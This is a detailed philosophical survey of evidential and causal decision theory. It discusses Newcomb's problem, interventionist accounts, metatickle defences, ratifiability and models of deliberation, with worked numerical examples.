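In Newcomb's problem, an earlier state of the agent influences both her choice and the prediction. We can add a variable for an intervention, with a single arrow from it to her choice. The intervention has no parents and does not affect the prediction, so the causal Markov condition makes the intervention and the prediction independent. They are linked only through the choice, which is a common effect of the intervention and the agent's earlier state, and a common effect creates no correlation between its causes until someone learns about it.

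Write d for whatever the agent is deciding on, and y for the possible contents of the opaque box. The shared rule is to choose the d with the highest value of:

sum over y of P(y | d) × V(d, y)

Suppose again that the predictor is 90% accurate, and that the agent's unconditional credence that the million is there is 0.5. If d is the act of taking one box, P(million | d) is 0.9, and the rule gives EDT's earlier values, which favour taking one box by $799,000. If d is an intervention to take one box, P(million | d) is 0.5, and the rule gives CDT's values, which favour taking both boxes by $1,000.

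Glymour and Meek thought that the right calculation depends on what one believes about the causes at work in the decision. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, however, thought it common sense that agents should always regard themselves as intervening. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, reports that Pearl avoided the name "causal decision theory" so as not to hint that there was any alternative.

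The two camps share a rule only if the probability of an outcome given an intervention is a conditional probability in the ordinary sense. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern doubts that this condition holds in Glymour and Meek's own model. Their intervention variable has an extra value, "no intervention", which they treat as the actual one. Every intervention therefore has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on an intervention are undefined in the usual sense. In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber defends the opposite thesis, that probabilities after an intervention can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind. The zero-probability problem does not arise if the agent gives each intervention a positive probability, as Stern's later work assumes.

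### When does an agent intervene?

In some everyday decisions, the agent clearly should regard herself as intervening. In Stern's example, Moriah wants to dye her skin yellow to look like a zombie at Halloween. People with yellowish skin are more likely to be fatigued, because iron deficiency causes both. But Moriah's plan comes from her wish for a good costume, not from her iron levels, so dyeing her skin is no evidence that she will be tired.

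In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, an agent who regards her choice as an intervention must think that the predictor's record is no evidence about this choice, even though she knows that the predictor has been right about people like her. The difficulty, as Stern puts it, is that she has no reason to regard herself as an exception.

Schwarz, in a 2017 blog post, *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, argues that there may be no intervention for the agent to make. A causal graph leaves out many minor causes, and an error term represents the omitted causes of a single variable. The error term must be independent of that variable's other causes. An intervention on the agent's choice has to come from the choice's error term. A predictor might be right only 90% of the time because the agent's earlier state leaves her choice partly open. But it might instead be because her state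 fully determines her choice and the predictor sometimes misreads her state. In that case, the choice has no error term, and an intervention on it is impossible.

Schwarz thinks she still has a real choice. She lacks libertarian free will, the freedom to make choices that prior causes do not determine, but philosophers dispute whether that idea makes sense. He adds that almost nobody thinks robots have such freedom, yet robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory to program them.

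Three cases in Stern's dissertation support the same point. If a predictor could not be wrong, nothing could make the agent's choice differ from the prediction, so she cannot intervene on her choice. She also cannot intervene if the predictor is 95% accurate and its errors are pure chance, or if its errors are caused only by fluctuations in air pressure, which she doesn't control. Stern thinks the evidential calculation is right in all three cases. With the 95% predictor, it gives an expected $950,000 for taking one box and $51,000 for taking both. To tell whether she can intervene, the agent therefore needs to know what causes the predictor's mistakes as well as how accurate it is.

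Even where the choice has an error term, that term may be the wrong basis for the agent's decision. Schwarz imagines that random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make her take one box. These fluctuations are independent of her earlier state, so they meet the technical definition of an intervention. But she doesn't control them, and they don't respond to what she believes or wants. It would be absurd for her to choose between the boxes by asking what to expect if a fluctuation moved her arm.

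An intervention can guide an agent only if it is her own act and is independent of whatever the predictor examined. Moriah's decision meets both requirements because her iron levels play no part in her reasons. The two are much harder to meet together in Newcomb's problem, because an act is the agent's own when her beliefs, desires and habits of reasoning produce it, and a good predictor will have studied exactly those.

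### Uncertain chances

Even if we grant that the agent intervenes, conditioning on her intervention can give advice that no causal theorist would accept. Stern found the problem, and Schwarz worked out an example. An agent knows that smoking does not cause cancer, that the two have a common cause, and that her own decision would be an intervention. She is unsure only about the chances, and has a credence of 0.5 in each of two hypotheses. According to H1, there is a 0.9 chance that she will intervene to smoke and a 0.9 chance that she will get cancer. According to H2, both chances are 0.1. Under each hypothesis, the intervention and the cancer are independent.

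Before she decides, her credence in cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and her credence that she will intervene to smoke is also 0.5. But intervening to smoke would be evidence for H1, which made it likely:

P(H1 | intervene) = 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 0.9

P(cancer | intervene) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If she intervenes not to smoke, the same steps give a cancer probability of 0.18. With the utilities used earlier for the smoking gene, +1 for smoking and −10 for cancer, the expected utility of smoking is 1 − 8.2 = −7.2 and that of abstaining is −1.8. Under the shared rule, she should therefore not smoke, although she is certain that smoking is harmless and that her decision is independent of the common cause.

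Her credences are not irrational. In Stern's example, one of two weather forecasters is right about the chances. The pessimist gives a 0.8 chance each to rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai, and the optimist gives each a 0.4 chance. Both treat the two events as independent. If you trust the forecasters equally, your credence in bad air should be 0.6. If you then see rain in New Orleans, the pessimist becomes twice as credible as the optimist, and your credence in bad air should rise to about 0.67, although neither place's weather affects the other's. Even if the Causal Markov Condition constrains the objective chances, it does not constrain the credences of someone who is unsure what those chances are.

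Zhang, Seidenfeld and Liu's reply would save the condition. On their approach, the agent keeps the candidate distributions separate instead of averaging them, so she never acquires the correlation. Stern accepts that this can be reasonable for someone who has no view about which distribution is more likely. But someone who is equally confident that a coin is fair and that it has two heads may surely have a credence of 0.75 in heads, which she gets by averaging.

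### Back to Lewis and Skyrms

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, repairs the proposal by giving up the shared rule. He returns to Lewis's formula and uses causal models as the dependency hypotheses. A causal model here is a graph together with the chances of its variables. Write K for a causal model and C for the agent's credence:

U(A) = sum over K of C(K) × [sum over outcomes O of P(O | do(A), K) × V(O)]

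The agent works out what an intervention would lead to within each model, then weights the models by her unconditional credences in them. In the example, H1 and H2 each keep a weight of 0.5 whatever she does. Smoking is worth 1 − 5 = −4 and abstaining is worth −5, so she should smoke.

Stern also had a practical reason for using causal models. James Joyce had complained that Lewis's dependency hypotheses are too detailed for anyone to consider. A causal model can be small because it needs to include only the variables that matter to the decision and their common causes.

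Schwarz replies that the repaired formula removes unwanted correlations twice. It weights the models by unconditional credence, which ignores any evidence the act gives about which model is true, and then uses the do-operator to cut the act off from its causes within each model. He thinks the weighting is enough. Newcomb's problem could have two models with the same graph, one in which the opaque box is certainly empty and one in which it certainly contains the million. Within either model, learning about the agent's choice cannot change the probability of the million, so ordinary conditional probabilities are enough, and taking both boxes comes out $1,000 better. The agent never has to ask whether she is intervening, so a determined choice or a twitching muscle causes no trouble. But this is more or less the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as its dependency hypotheses.

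After talking to Stern, Schwarz partly withdrew the reply. In his post *IDT again* (IDT is "interventionist decision theory"), he explains that his two models break the Minimality Condition, a standard rule of causal modelling. It forbids any arrow that the modeller could delete without violating the Causal Markov Condition. If the box is certain to be full, its contents do not vary with the prediction, so the arrow from the prediction to the contents is superfluous. The modeller could insist that the contents still depend on the prediction, but then taking one box would again be evidence that the million is there.

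Someone who uses only standard models therefore seems to need a single model for Newcomb's problem, at least if she knows the predictor's success rate. She then has no alternative models to weight, so only the do-operator could produce the causal advice. Schwarz doubts that she may use it, because she should be confident that the predictor foresaw whatever she decides. He concludes that Stern's 2017 theory also recommends acting on mere correlations in such problems, and became more doubtful about causal models in decision theory generally.

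This is less of a problem for Lewis. His hypothesis that the opaque box is full is not a standard causal model and need not satisfy Minimality. His formula recommends taking both boxes even if the agent's choice is fully determined and she is certain that it is. A causal theorist therefore doesn't need to claim that choices are interventions. If she doesn't make that claim, Glymour and Meek's diagnosis does not apply to her, because she and the one-boxer may agree completely about how the choice comes about and still disagree about how to weight the hypotheses.

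### Not knowing whether one is intervening

Glymour and Meek advise agents to find out whether their choice is an intervention and then calculate accordingly, but some agents won't be able to find out. Stern considers this problem in a chapter of his dissertation, a later version of which he published as a paper in 2019. If 100 people face Newcomb's problem, and ten of them have free will and make choices no predictor can foresee, but none of the ten knows this about herself, then each of the 100 should be 10% confident that her choice is an intervention.

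An obvious rule is to average the causal and evidential values, weighting the causal value by the agent's confidence that she is intervening. With a 95% predictor, the evidential calculation favours one box by $899,000 and the causal calculation favours both boxes by $1,000, so the average favours both boxes only if her confidence exceeds 899/900, or about 99.9%. The threshold can be much lower. With the earlier figures for the smoking gene, the evidential calculation favours abstaining by 0.5 and the causal one favours smoking by 1, so the average favours smoking if her confidence exceeds one third.

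Stern rejects this averaging rule because an agent's decision can be independent of one cause of her act but not of another. Suppose Moriah learns that an obsession with Halloween makes children more likely to have yellow skin and to be ostracised. She doesn't know whether she has the obsession. If she does, it might well cause her wish to dye her skin, whereas her iron levels certainly don't. The averaging rule treats all failures to intervene alike, so under it she has to worry about fatigue as well as ostracism.

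His own rule conditions on the agent's intention to perform an act, and lets the causal models differ over what causes the intention:

U(A) = sum over K of C(K) × V(intention to do A, K)

Some of Moriah's models have an arrow from the obsession to her intention, but none has an arrow from iron deficiency to her intention, so only the risk of being ostracised counts. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, Stern's rule recommends taking one box. In the smoking gene case, the rule counts the correlation between smoking and cancer unless the agent is sure that her genes do not influence her intention. Stern accepts this result, though he recognises that it conflicts with a near-consensus that one should smoke in that case.

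How much this rule differs from EDT depends on how one states EDT. Stern compares it with a somewhat crude version, as he admits, that conditions on having yellow skin. Moriah knows that any new yellow on her skin will be dye, so an evidential theorist who uses all her evidence will not worry about iron either. If Moriah is certain of a single causal model, Stern's rule amounts to EDT applied to intentions. It differs from EDT only when her intention is evidence about which model is true, because it ignores that evidence.

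### Crystal balls and birthweight

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, accepted that we should understand CDT in terms of interventions, and extended this approach to "exotic" cases involving crystal balls and time travellers. He considered only agents who are certain of one causal model, so the problem of uncertain chances does not arise. In exotic cases, the agent already knows something about the results of her choice. A time traveller who wants to save the books in the library of Alexandria knows before she leaves that they are missing today. Perhaps she should conclude that if she prevented the fire, the books would end up hidden, a possibility that Glymour suggested to Hitchcock. She needs a way to combine what she knows about the outcome with the supposition that she intervenes.

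Stern's birthweight case shows what can go wrong. You are pregnant, and an oracle tells you that your baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if their mothers smoked, because an underweight baby whose mother didn't smoke is more likely to have a dangerous genetic condition. You find smoking slightly unpleasant and must decide whether to start.

Smoking and the genetic condition both cause low birthweight, and neither affects the other. Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition, and that the numbers of underweight babies in a thousand pregnancies of each kind would be as follows:

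| | Underweight babies with the condition | Underweight babies without it | Share of underweight babies with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mothers made to smoke | 90 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 25% |
| Mothers kept from smoking | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 67% |

Before you hear from the oracle, an intervention to smoke tells you nothing about your baby's genes. Once you know that the baby will be underweight, the intervention is evidence against the genetic condition, because smoking would also explain the low weight. This correlation is consistent with the Causal Markov Condition, since you have learned about a common effect of smoking and the genetic condition. If the utilities of the genetic condition and smoking are −100 and −1, the shared rule values smoking at −26 and abstaining at about −67. According to CDT, you should abstain, since smoking cannot change the baby's genes.

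The answer depends on whether you suppose an intervention before or after learning the baby's weight. The figures of 25% and 67% come from supposing the intervention first. You could instead learn the weight first, hold your resulting credence about the baby's genes fixed, and then suppose an intervention. In that case, if you initially thought you were equally likely to smoke or abstain, your credence in the condition would be about 36% whether or not you smoke, and you should abstain.

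Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* (2021) proposes another way of updating for such cases. You should update as if something from outside had made the baby underweight, not just on the fact that the baby will be underweight. The probability of the genetic condition then stays at 10% whether or not you smoke, and you should abstain. This gives the causal answer, but it needs a justification, because you learned that the baby would be underweight, not that anything outside your control would make it so.

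In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow defines foreknowledge as knowledge of the future that the future events themselves cause. He answers the objection that oracles are too far-fetched to matter by arguing that even someone who thinks foreknowledge is impossible can allow that it might be rational to take seriously the possibility of having it. He concludes that if a causal theorist accepts certain lessons about these cases, foreknowledge poses no new threat to the resulting version of CDT.

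### The chances of genuine choices

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern tries to rescue the shared rule itself. He explains in *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* that he does so because he is unwilling to say that Newcomb's problem simply rewards irrationality. He wants causal advice to fit the truism that we should choose whatever we expect to leave us better off.

The rescue depends on a small theorem. Suppose that several probability distributions all make X and Y independent, and that they all give X the same probability, c. Then X and Y are also independent in any weighted average of these distributions. To see why, write w for the weight on each distribution P. In the average, the probability of X given Y is:

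(sum of w × P(X and Y)) / (sum of w × P(Y)) = (sum of w × c × P(Y)) / (sum of w × P(Y)) = c

In the smoking example, this condition fails because the intervention has a chance of 0.9 under H1 and 0.1 under H2. If the chance were the same under both, intervening would not be evidence for either hypothesis, and the agent's credence in cancer would stay at 0.5.

Stern offers two constraints on genuine choice that would guarantee this. According to Chance Transparency, a choice is genuine only if the agent is certain what chance she has of taking each option. This draws on a popular idea in the philosophy of action, that we know what we are likely to do without observing ourselves. According to Chance Indifference, a choice is genuine only if every option has the same chance. The thought behind it is that a choice is not fully yours if the chances already favor one option.

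Either constraint deals with uncertain chances if the agent applies it to herself, but transparency does not help with the birthweight case. Even if you know all the chances before and after the oracle speaks, smoking will still be correlated with the baby's genes. Indifference gives Stern the justification that his updating rule lacked. With the figures above, if smoking and abstaining start with equal chances, the news that the baby will be underweight raises the chance that you will smoke to about 73%. The chances are then unequal, so the choice is no longer genuine. If something from outside fixes the baby's weight, however, the chances stay equal. So a person who wants to choose genuinely has a reason to update as if the weight had been fixed from outside.

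Gallow applied Stern's updating rule to agents who are certain that what they foresee will result from the choice they are making. Stern replies that such agents can be certain that they are not genuinely choosing, so Stern's approach implies that it doesn't matter what they do.

That is a large concession, and indifference also has odd results in ordinary life. It implies that someone who almost always refuses cigarettes is not making a genuine choice when she refuses one tonight. Upbringing, genes and character incline people towards one option in most of their decisions, and a theory of rational choice that did not apply to those decisions would be of little use. Stern allows that his constraints, and even the requirement that choices be interventions, may be too demanding. If they are, he thinks this may be the start of a new argument against causal advice.

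### Is there a choice to make?

A two-boxer can remain an interventionist by accepting this consequence. On the view Stern sets out for her, the agent in Newcomb's problem should be confident that she isn't intervening, and therefore that she isn't making a genuine choice. But on this view the standards of rationality apply only to genuine choices, so she should consider only the possibilities in which she is intervening, and take both boxes. Stern notes that some non-interventionists also deny that the choice is genuine, and cites Richard Jeffrey's last book (2004) and Peter Slezak's work (2006, 2023).

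A voter can sensibly ignore every possibility except a tie, because her vote makes no difference otherwise. It is less clear that an agent may ignore the possibility that she is not intervening. If she isn't, she will still deliberate, take one box or two, and leave with a million or a thousand. The two-boxer can say that other causes will have settled the result in that case, but they settle it through her deliberation, which she still has to carry out.

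J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that if people's characters determine which boxes they take, it is pointless for them to ask which choice is reasonable. Michael Dummett disagreed. In a 1986 passage that Stern quotes, he wrote that the thought that the predictor already knows may fill him with despair, "but it will not help me to decide". For Dummett, the question would be pointless only if the agent expected to end up with the same boxes whatever she decided, for example because she would be unable to leave the $1,000 behind when the opaque box was empty. Stern sided with Dummett in his dissertation, holding that an agent has a decision to make as long as she does not know what she will do and believes that she will do whatever she decides.

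Dummett's test seems the better one. It counts people as choosing even if their actions are determined or they have firm habits, but it excludes someone whose muscles will move her arm regardless of what she decides. The agent in Newcomb's problem passes the test. If she did not, neither EDT nor CDT could be giving her bad advice, and Newcomb's problem would be no reason to want a new theory. But counting only interventions as genuine choices would also undermine Glymour and Meek's account of the dispute, which allows that an agent might face a decision without intervening, and that the evidential advice would then be correct. There would be no such decisions, so the one-boxer could no longer be said to give the right advice for a different kind of case.

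## Does knowing one's own mind remove the disagreement?

Some evidential theorists have tried to reach the same advice as CDT without appealing to interventions or changing their formula. They argue that if an agent knows enough about why she is inclined towards an act, the act gives her no further evidence about things it cannot affect. According to *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), Ellery Eells gave the most thorough defence of the view that CDT is superfluous because EDT already gives correct answers wherever a theory of rational choice is relevant. If he was right, we don't need a causal theory, and the conflict gives us no reason to look for a third one.

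### Tickles and metatickles

Suppose you feel a tickle in your little finger if the million is in the opaque box, and feel nothing if it isn't. Once you have noticed whether your finger tickles, your choice gives you no further information about the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

In the smoking gene case, a craving could do the same job. Suppose the gene makes people smoke only by giving them a craving, which 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers have. The earlier smoking rates then require that 87.5% of people with the craving smoke, and 12.5% of people without it. An agent's risk of cancer depends on what she knows about herself:

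| | Risk if she smokes | Risk if she abstains |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't know whether she has the craving | 25% | 10% |
| She knows she has it | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| She knows she doesn't | 7.5% | 7.5% |

With the earlier utilities, +1 for smoking and −10 for cancer, EDT values smoking at −1.75 and abstaining at −2.75 for someone who knows she has the craving. For someone who knows she doesn't have it, the values are 0.25 and −0.75. EDT therefore recommends smoking to both, as CDT does.

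But not every common cause produces a feeling that the agent can notice. Eells argued that a sophisticated agent always has something just as good, her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person perform an act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best, and that she believes this. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the rest of the argument in symbols. Let A be the act, C the common cause and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Since C influences A only through T:

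P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

The agent knows T, so she gives it probability 1 and can leave it out:

P(A | C) = P(A | not C)

Probabilistic independence is symmetric, so:

P(C | A) = P(C | not A)

The act is therefore no evidence about the common cause. If the act and the outcome are correlated only because of that cause, the act is no evidence about the outcome either. The evidential and causal formulas then give the outcome the same weight.

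The common cause might instead affect which decision rule the agent follows. Eells replied that the agent will regard this influence as insignificant compared with her training and everything else that makes her rational. This is plausible for a smoking gene but less so for Newcomb's problem, where the predictor may have looked for this influence. The agent could perhaps deal with this difficulty by including her decision rule in what she knows about herself.

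Huttegger finds a larger gap in the argument. Eells's basic version doesn't make clear which beliefs and desires T describes. An evidential agent in Newcomb's problem begins with beliefs that favour taking one box. When she notices this, she has evidence that the predictor foresaw her taking one box. If her choice could give her no further evidence about the prediction, she should take both. But now she is inclined to take both, and the predictor may have foreseen that too. We need to know where this reasoning ends to tell whether self-knowledge removes the correlation between her choice and the prediction.

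### Ratifiable decisions

Richard Jeffrey's answer was that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. He proposed that she should choose a ratifiable act, one that still looks best on the supposition that she has finally decided on it. Write D(A) for the decision to do A. Then A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B:

V(A, given D(A)) ≥ V(B, given D(A))

To compare A and B in this way, she must be able to imagine deciding on one act and performing another without changing her mind. Jeffrey's examples were a stroke that prevents her from confessing after she has decided to, and a truth drug that makes her confess after she has decided not to.

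Jeffrey applied the test to two prisoners like those described earlier, except that each serves four years if both confess, and a prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses serves ten. A prisoner's decision to confess is strong evidence that her partner will confess. Jeffrey assumed that, given this decision, her act is no further evidence about her partner. She then expects four years if she confesses and ten if something keeps her silent, so confession is ratifiable. Given a decision to stay silent, she expects one year if she stays silent and none if something makes her confess, so silence is not ratifiable. EDT's original rule recommends silence, but the new rule, like CDT, recommends confession.

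Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which anything that might stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision to confess is likely to affect her partner in the same way. Even after she has decided to confess, staying silent would be evidence that her partner will stay silent too. She then expects four years if she confesses and one if she stays silent, and silence is the only ratifiable act. Jeffrey still thought she should confess, and by 1983 he had given up his proposal.

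In *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Sobel (1986) considers van Fraassen's variant possible but doubts that it is plausible, because it is hard to say what would interfere with both prisoners after they had decided. A similar case is easier to describe in Newcomb's problem. The predictor only has to be good at foreseeing which boxes the agent actually takes, including when she fails to carry out her decision. Suppose it is 90% accurate about this whatever she decides. An agent who has decided on both boxes then expects $101,000 if she takes both and $900,000 if she slips and takes only one. So only one-boxing is ratifiable.

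### Skyrms's model of deliberation

Brian Skyrms modelled how an agent's credences change as she deliberates. In his model, her credence that she will take both boxes rises while taking both has the higher evidential value, falls while taking one does, and stays the same when the values are equal. The idea is that an agent who knows she follows EDT should become more confident that she will perform whichever act currently looks better.

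Now let g be the probability of the million given that she takes one box, minus its probability given that she takes both. With the usual prizes:

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × g − $1,000

The values are equal when g = 0.001. If deliberation left g unchanged, one-boxing would keep looking better and the agent would become almost certain to take one box. To represent the growth of self-knowledge, Skyrms assumed that g shrinks continuously to zero as x approaches 0 or 1. Eells and Jeffrey had both thought that an agent who is nearly certain what she will do has learned what she could from her beliefs and desires.

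One function that fits this assumption is g = 3.2 × x × (1 − x). It gives g = 0.8 when the agent is evenly undecided, which matches the 90%-accurate predictor.

| Credence in taking both boxes (x) | g | What looks better | What happens to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | Both boxes | It rises |
| About 0.0003 | 0.001 | Neither | It stays the same |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | One box | It falls |
| About 0.9997 | 0.001 | Neither | It stays the same |
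| 0.9999 | 0.0003 | Both boxes | It rises |

An agent who starts out undecided moves towards one-boxing and settles where x is about 0.0003. This balance is stable because a slightly lower x makes taking both boxes look better, which raises x, and a slightly higher x makes taking one box look better, which lowers it. The balance at 0.9997 is unstable because any small change in x grows, so to end up certain of taking both boxes, she must begin more than 99.97% confident that she will. The exact figures depend on the chosen function, but Skyrms's assumptions always produce a stable state of indecision close to one-boxing, in which he wrote that the agent is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

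In this state of indecision, the two acts have equal evidential value, so EDT arguably permits either. According to CDT, taking both boxes is still better by $1,000 and taking one is impermissible, so the disagreement remains.

Eells (1984), in *Metatickles and the dynamics of deliberation*, replied with a model that doesn't follow Skyrms's rule for how x changes. In this model, the agent may feel an urgency to act, which makes her avoid indecision late in deliberation. Eells argued that she would then take both boxes. Huttegger objects that whether someone rushes or procrastinates is not part of the preferences EDT works with, so Eells had in effect developed a new, deliberative decision theory. Huttegger also doubts that urgency alone would lead her to take two boxes instead of one. An agent stuck in Skyrms's state of indecision is already almost certain that she will take one box, so if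 she is merely in a hurry, she seems more likely to do that.

### Letting the correlation fade

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for x but replaces his assumption about g. Skyrms's assumption equates finishing deliberation with being certain of what one will do, but someone might finish and still be undecided. And in Skyrms's state of indecision, the agent's choice remains correlated with the contents of the box, so she hasn't reached the self-knowledge Eells described.

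In Huttegger's model, as the agent learns about her own inclinations, the higher of the two conditional probabilities of the million falls and the lower one rises, however confident she is about what she will do. Once they are equal, they stay equal.

Suppose an undecided agent faces the 90%-accurate predictor, and assume for simplicity that the two conditional probabilities always add up to one. They start at 0.9 given one box and 0.1 given both. One-boxing looks better, so her credence that she will take both boxes begins to fall. Meanwhile the probabilities move towards each other, and when they reach 0.5005 and 0.4995, the two acts have the same value. In Skyrms's model, deliberation would stop there. In Huttegger's, the probabilities keep converging, so taking both boxes starts to look better and her credence that she will do so rises to 1.

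She ends up thinking the million is as likely to be there as not, but only because of the simplifying assumption. If the two probabilities can vary independently, she still becomes certain that she will take both boxes, but her final opinion about the million depends on further details. In one version, she becomes certain that the opaque box is empty.

Huttegger argues that a rational agent has no reason to stop thinking just because two acts look equally good. As long as her choice is correlated with what is in the box, more thought may give her relevant information. Her indecision is also fragile in this larger model, since even a slight weakening of the correlation makes taking both boxes better and starts her deliberating again.

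This answers Skyrms's objection, but it relies heavily on the assumption that the probabilities converge. Once they are equal, taking both boxes looks better by dominance. How close to equal they must be depends on the stakes. In Newcomb's problem with a 90%-accurate predictor, self-knowledge must reduce the difference, g, from 0.8 to below 0.001, about one eight-hundredth of its original size. The smoking gene case requires a much smaller reduction. Smokers have a 15-point higher risk of cancer than non-smokers, and EDT favours smoking once the difference is below 10 points, so removing slightly more than a third of it is enough. People may well know their own cravings that accurately, but it is harder to believe that they know their own minds well enough to cancel almost everything a good predictor has learned about them.

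### Agents who do not fully know themselves

David Lewis accepted that the tickle defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he wanted decision theory to advise partly rational people too. Such a person may be influenced by something other than her beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell how strong those beliefs and desires are. She can then face a moderate Newcomb problem, and we can still ask which choice would be rational for her.

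Huttegger replies that CDT is also demanding, since an agent needs credences about every relevant way outcomes might depend on her acts. He wants to compare the best versions of the two theories, and treats who can use them as a separate question. He also cites Robert Stalnaker's point that access to one's own beliefs need not be conscious or articulate, since beliefs about one's beliefs can be unconscious just as other beliefs can.

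The reply is fair if the aim is to compare ideal agents. But Lewis's partly rational agent can still follow EDT, using whatever conditional probabilities her limited self-knowledge supports. She will get different advice from EDT and CDT, and learning that the two would agree if she knew herself better doesn't help her.

Huttegger accepts that the probabilities may not converge, even for agents with access to their beliefs and desires. Deliberation may cycle without producing information, or the agent may think that the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. For him, an agent acts with integrity if her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts as correct. If everything she knows about herself fails to screen off her choice from the million, she must think that something else is influencing her. He concludes that the theories conflict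 only when an agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

Huttegger's position is weaker than one suggested by Frank Ramsey, who held that an agent's present volition is, for her, irrelevant to any past event. If Ramsey was right, no one choosing between the boxes can treat her own choice as evidence about the prediction. Huttegger allows her to do so if she believes hidden factors influence her. A causal theorist who believes this about herself will still take both boxes, but Huttegger thinks she may be choosing correctly for the wrong reasons.

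Someone can face the conflict without lacking integrity. Her choice may depend entirely on her beliefs, desires and decision rule even though she can't tell exactly how strong her desires are. A predictor who has measured them more accurately than she can then has evidence that she lacks. Huttegger excludes her by assuming that agents have introspective access. Neal's definition of Newcomb's problem, which requires the predictor to remain accurate whatever the agent knows about herself, describes people in her position or people subject to hidden influences. Huttegger explains why an ideally self-aware agent would not face that problem, but not what someone who does face it should do.

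### Where no act is dominant

In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the agent believes about the million, so an evidential agent will take both once her act is no longer evidence about what is in the box. In cases without a dominant act, her choice also depends on what she believes at that point.

Sobel illustrates this with someone in a cinema who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. She also thinks that the cinema flashes a subliminal signal whenever popcorn is available, and that she will almost certainly go for some only if the signal has influenced her. Sobel ranks the outcomes without numbers, but suppose they have these utilities:

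| | Popcorn available | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −5 | 0 |

If she is 5% confident that there is popcorn, CDT values going at −9 and staying at −0.25, so it recommends staying in her seat. If her confidence would be 95% given that she goes and 3% given that she stays, EDT values going at 9 and staying at −0.15. As she deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will go, and therefore more confident that there is popcorn. Once her act is no longer evidence about the popcorn, she may be 95% sure that there is some, and going still looks best. CDT would also recommend going given her new credences, but a causal agent who began with the same opinions would have stayed in her seat and never acquired those credences.

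Her reasoning need not end this way. If she recognised early enough that she was inclined to go because of a calculation rather than a signal, the correlation would disappear while she still thought popcorn unlikely, and she would stay. But Sobel's case shows that making the act independent of the state is not enough to guarantee the causal advice. Jeffrey's test can fail here too. If she had decided to stay and then found herself going, this would suggest that the signal had worked on her, so staying is not ratifiable. Sobel considers this version of the story natural, unlike van Fraassen's.

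Sobel adds in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991) that even ideal causal and evidential maximisers would hope for different things in some cases where the act is someone else's. An evidential theorist might hope to hear that her brother doesn't smoke, because that would be good news about his genes. Her knowledge of her own beliefs and desires doesn't affect the correlation between his smoking and his genes.

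Khan finds that the course of deliberation also matters in Death in Damascus, a case in which CDT favours whichever act the agent is not about to perform. Death, a reliable predictor, has made an appointment with Tereza for tomorrow in the city where he expects her to be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0, and fleeing lowers either value by 1.

| | Death goes to Damascus | Death goes to Aleppo |
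|---|---|---|
| Tereza stays | 0 | 10 |
| Tereza flees | 9 | −1 |

EDT recommends staying, since Death will probably find her either way and fleeing lowers her payoff. Causal theorists who model deliberation have instead arrived at a mixed act, fleeing with a probability slightly below one half, which Khan gives as 0.474. If Death is right 99% of the time, equating the causal values of staying and fleeing with these payoffs gives about 0.449, but Khan's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

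Huttegger's model may not lead an evidential agent to the same mixed act. Let s be the probability that Death is in Aleppo given that Tereza stays, and f the probability that he is there given that she flees. Staying is then worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so the two are equal when s + f = 0.9. Suppose that s and f move towards each other by equal amounts, which Khan considers a plausible way for them to converge. Their sum never changes, so the act that looks better at the start looks better throughout. With a 99% reliable Death, s is initially 0.01 and f is 0.99, which add up to 1, so Tereza becomes certain that she will stay. If the sum had started below 0.9, she would have become certain that she would flee.

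In Newcomb's problem, the acts are equally good when the difference between the two conditional probabilities is 0.001. Convergence reduces the difference to zero, so the difference must pass through 0.001. Khan's analysis confirms Huttegger's result for Newcomb's problem and explains why it doesn't carry over to Death in Damascus. For Tereza to reach the mixed act by deliberating, the probabilities would have to converge in some other way, and at exactly the right speed relative to the change in her credence that she will flee. Khan considers such a reconciliation forced.

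### A better EDT or a new theory?

The original metatickle defence is a claim about the evidence that rational agents have. Where the claim is true, unrevised EDT recommends the causal act. Jeffrey's ratifiability test revises EDT by replacing the rule of maximising expected value with a rule about which decisions to make. Sobel considers this revision conservative because it introduces only a distinction between decisions and acts, and no causal notions.

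Huttegger's agent always evaluates acts by EDT's formula, but the model also requires her to keep deliberating until she has the relevant self-knowledge. Huttegger supports this with James Joyce's view that a fully rational decision must use all the available information. Joyce's requirement concerns evidence, and he applies it to CDT, so it adds less to EDT than Eells's urgency to act does.

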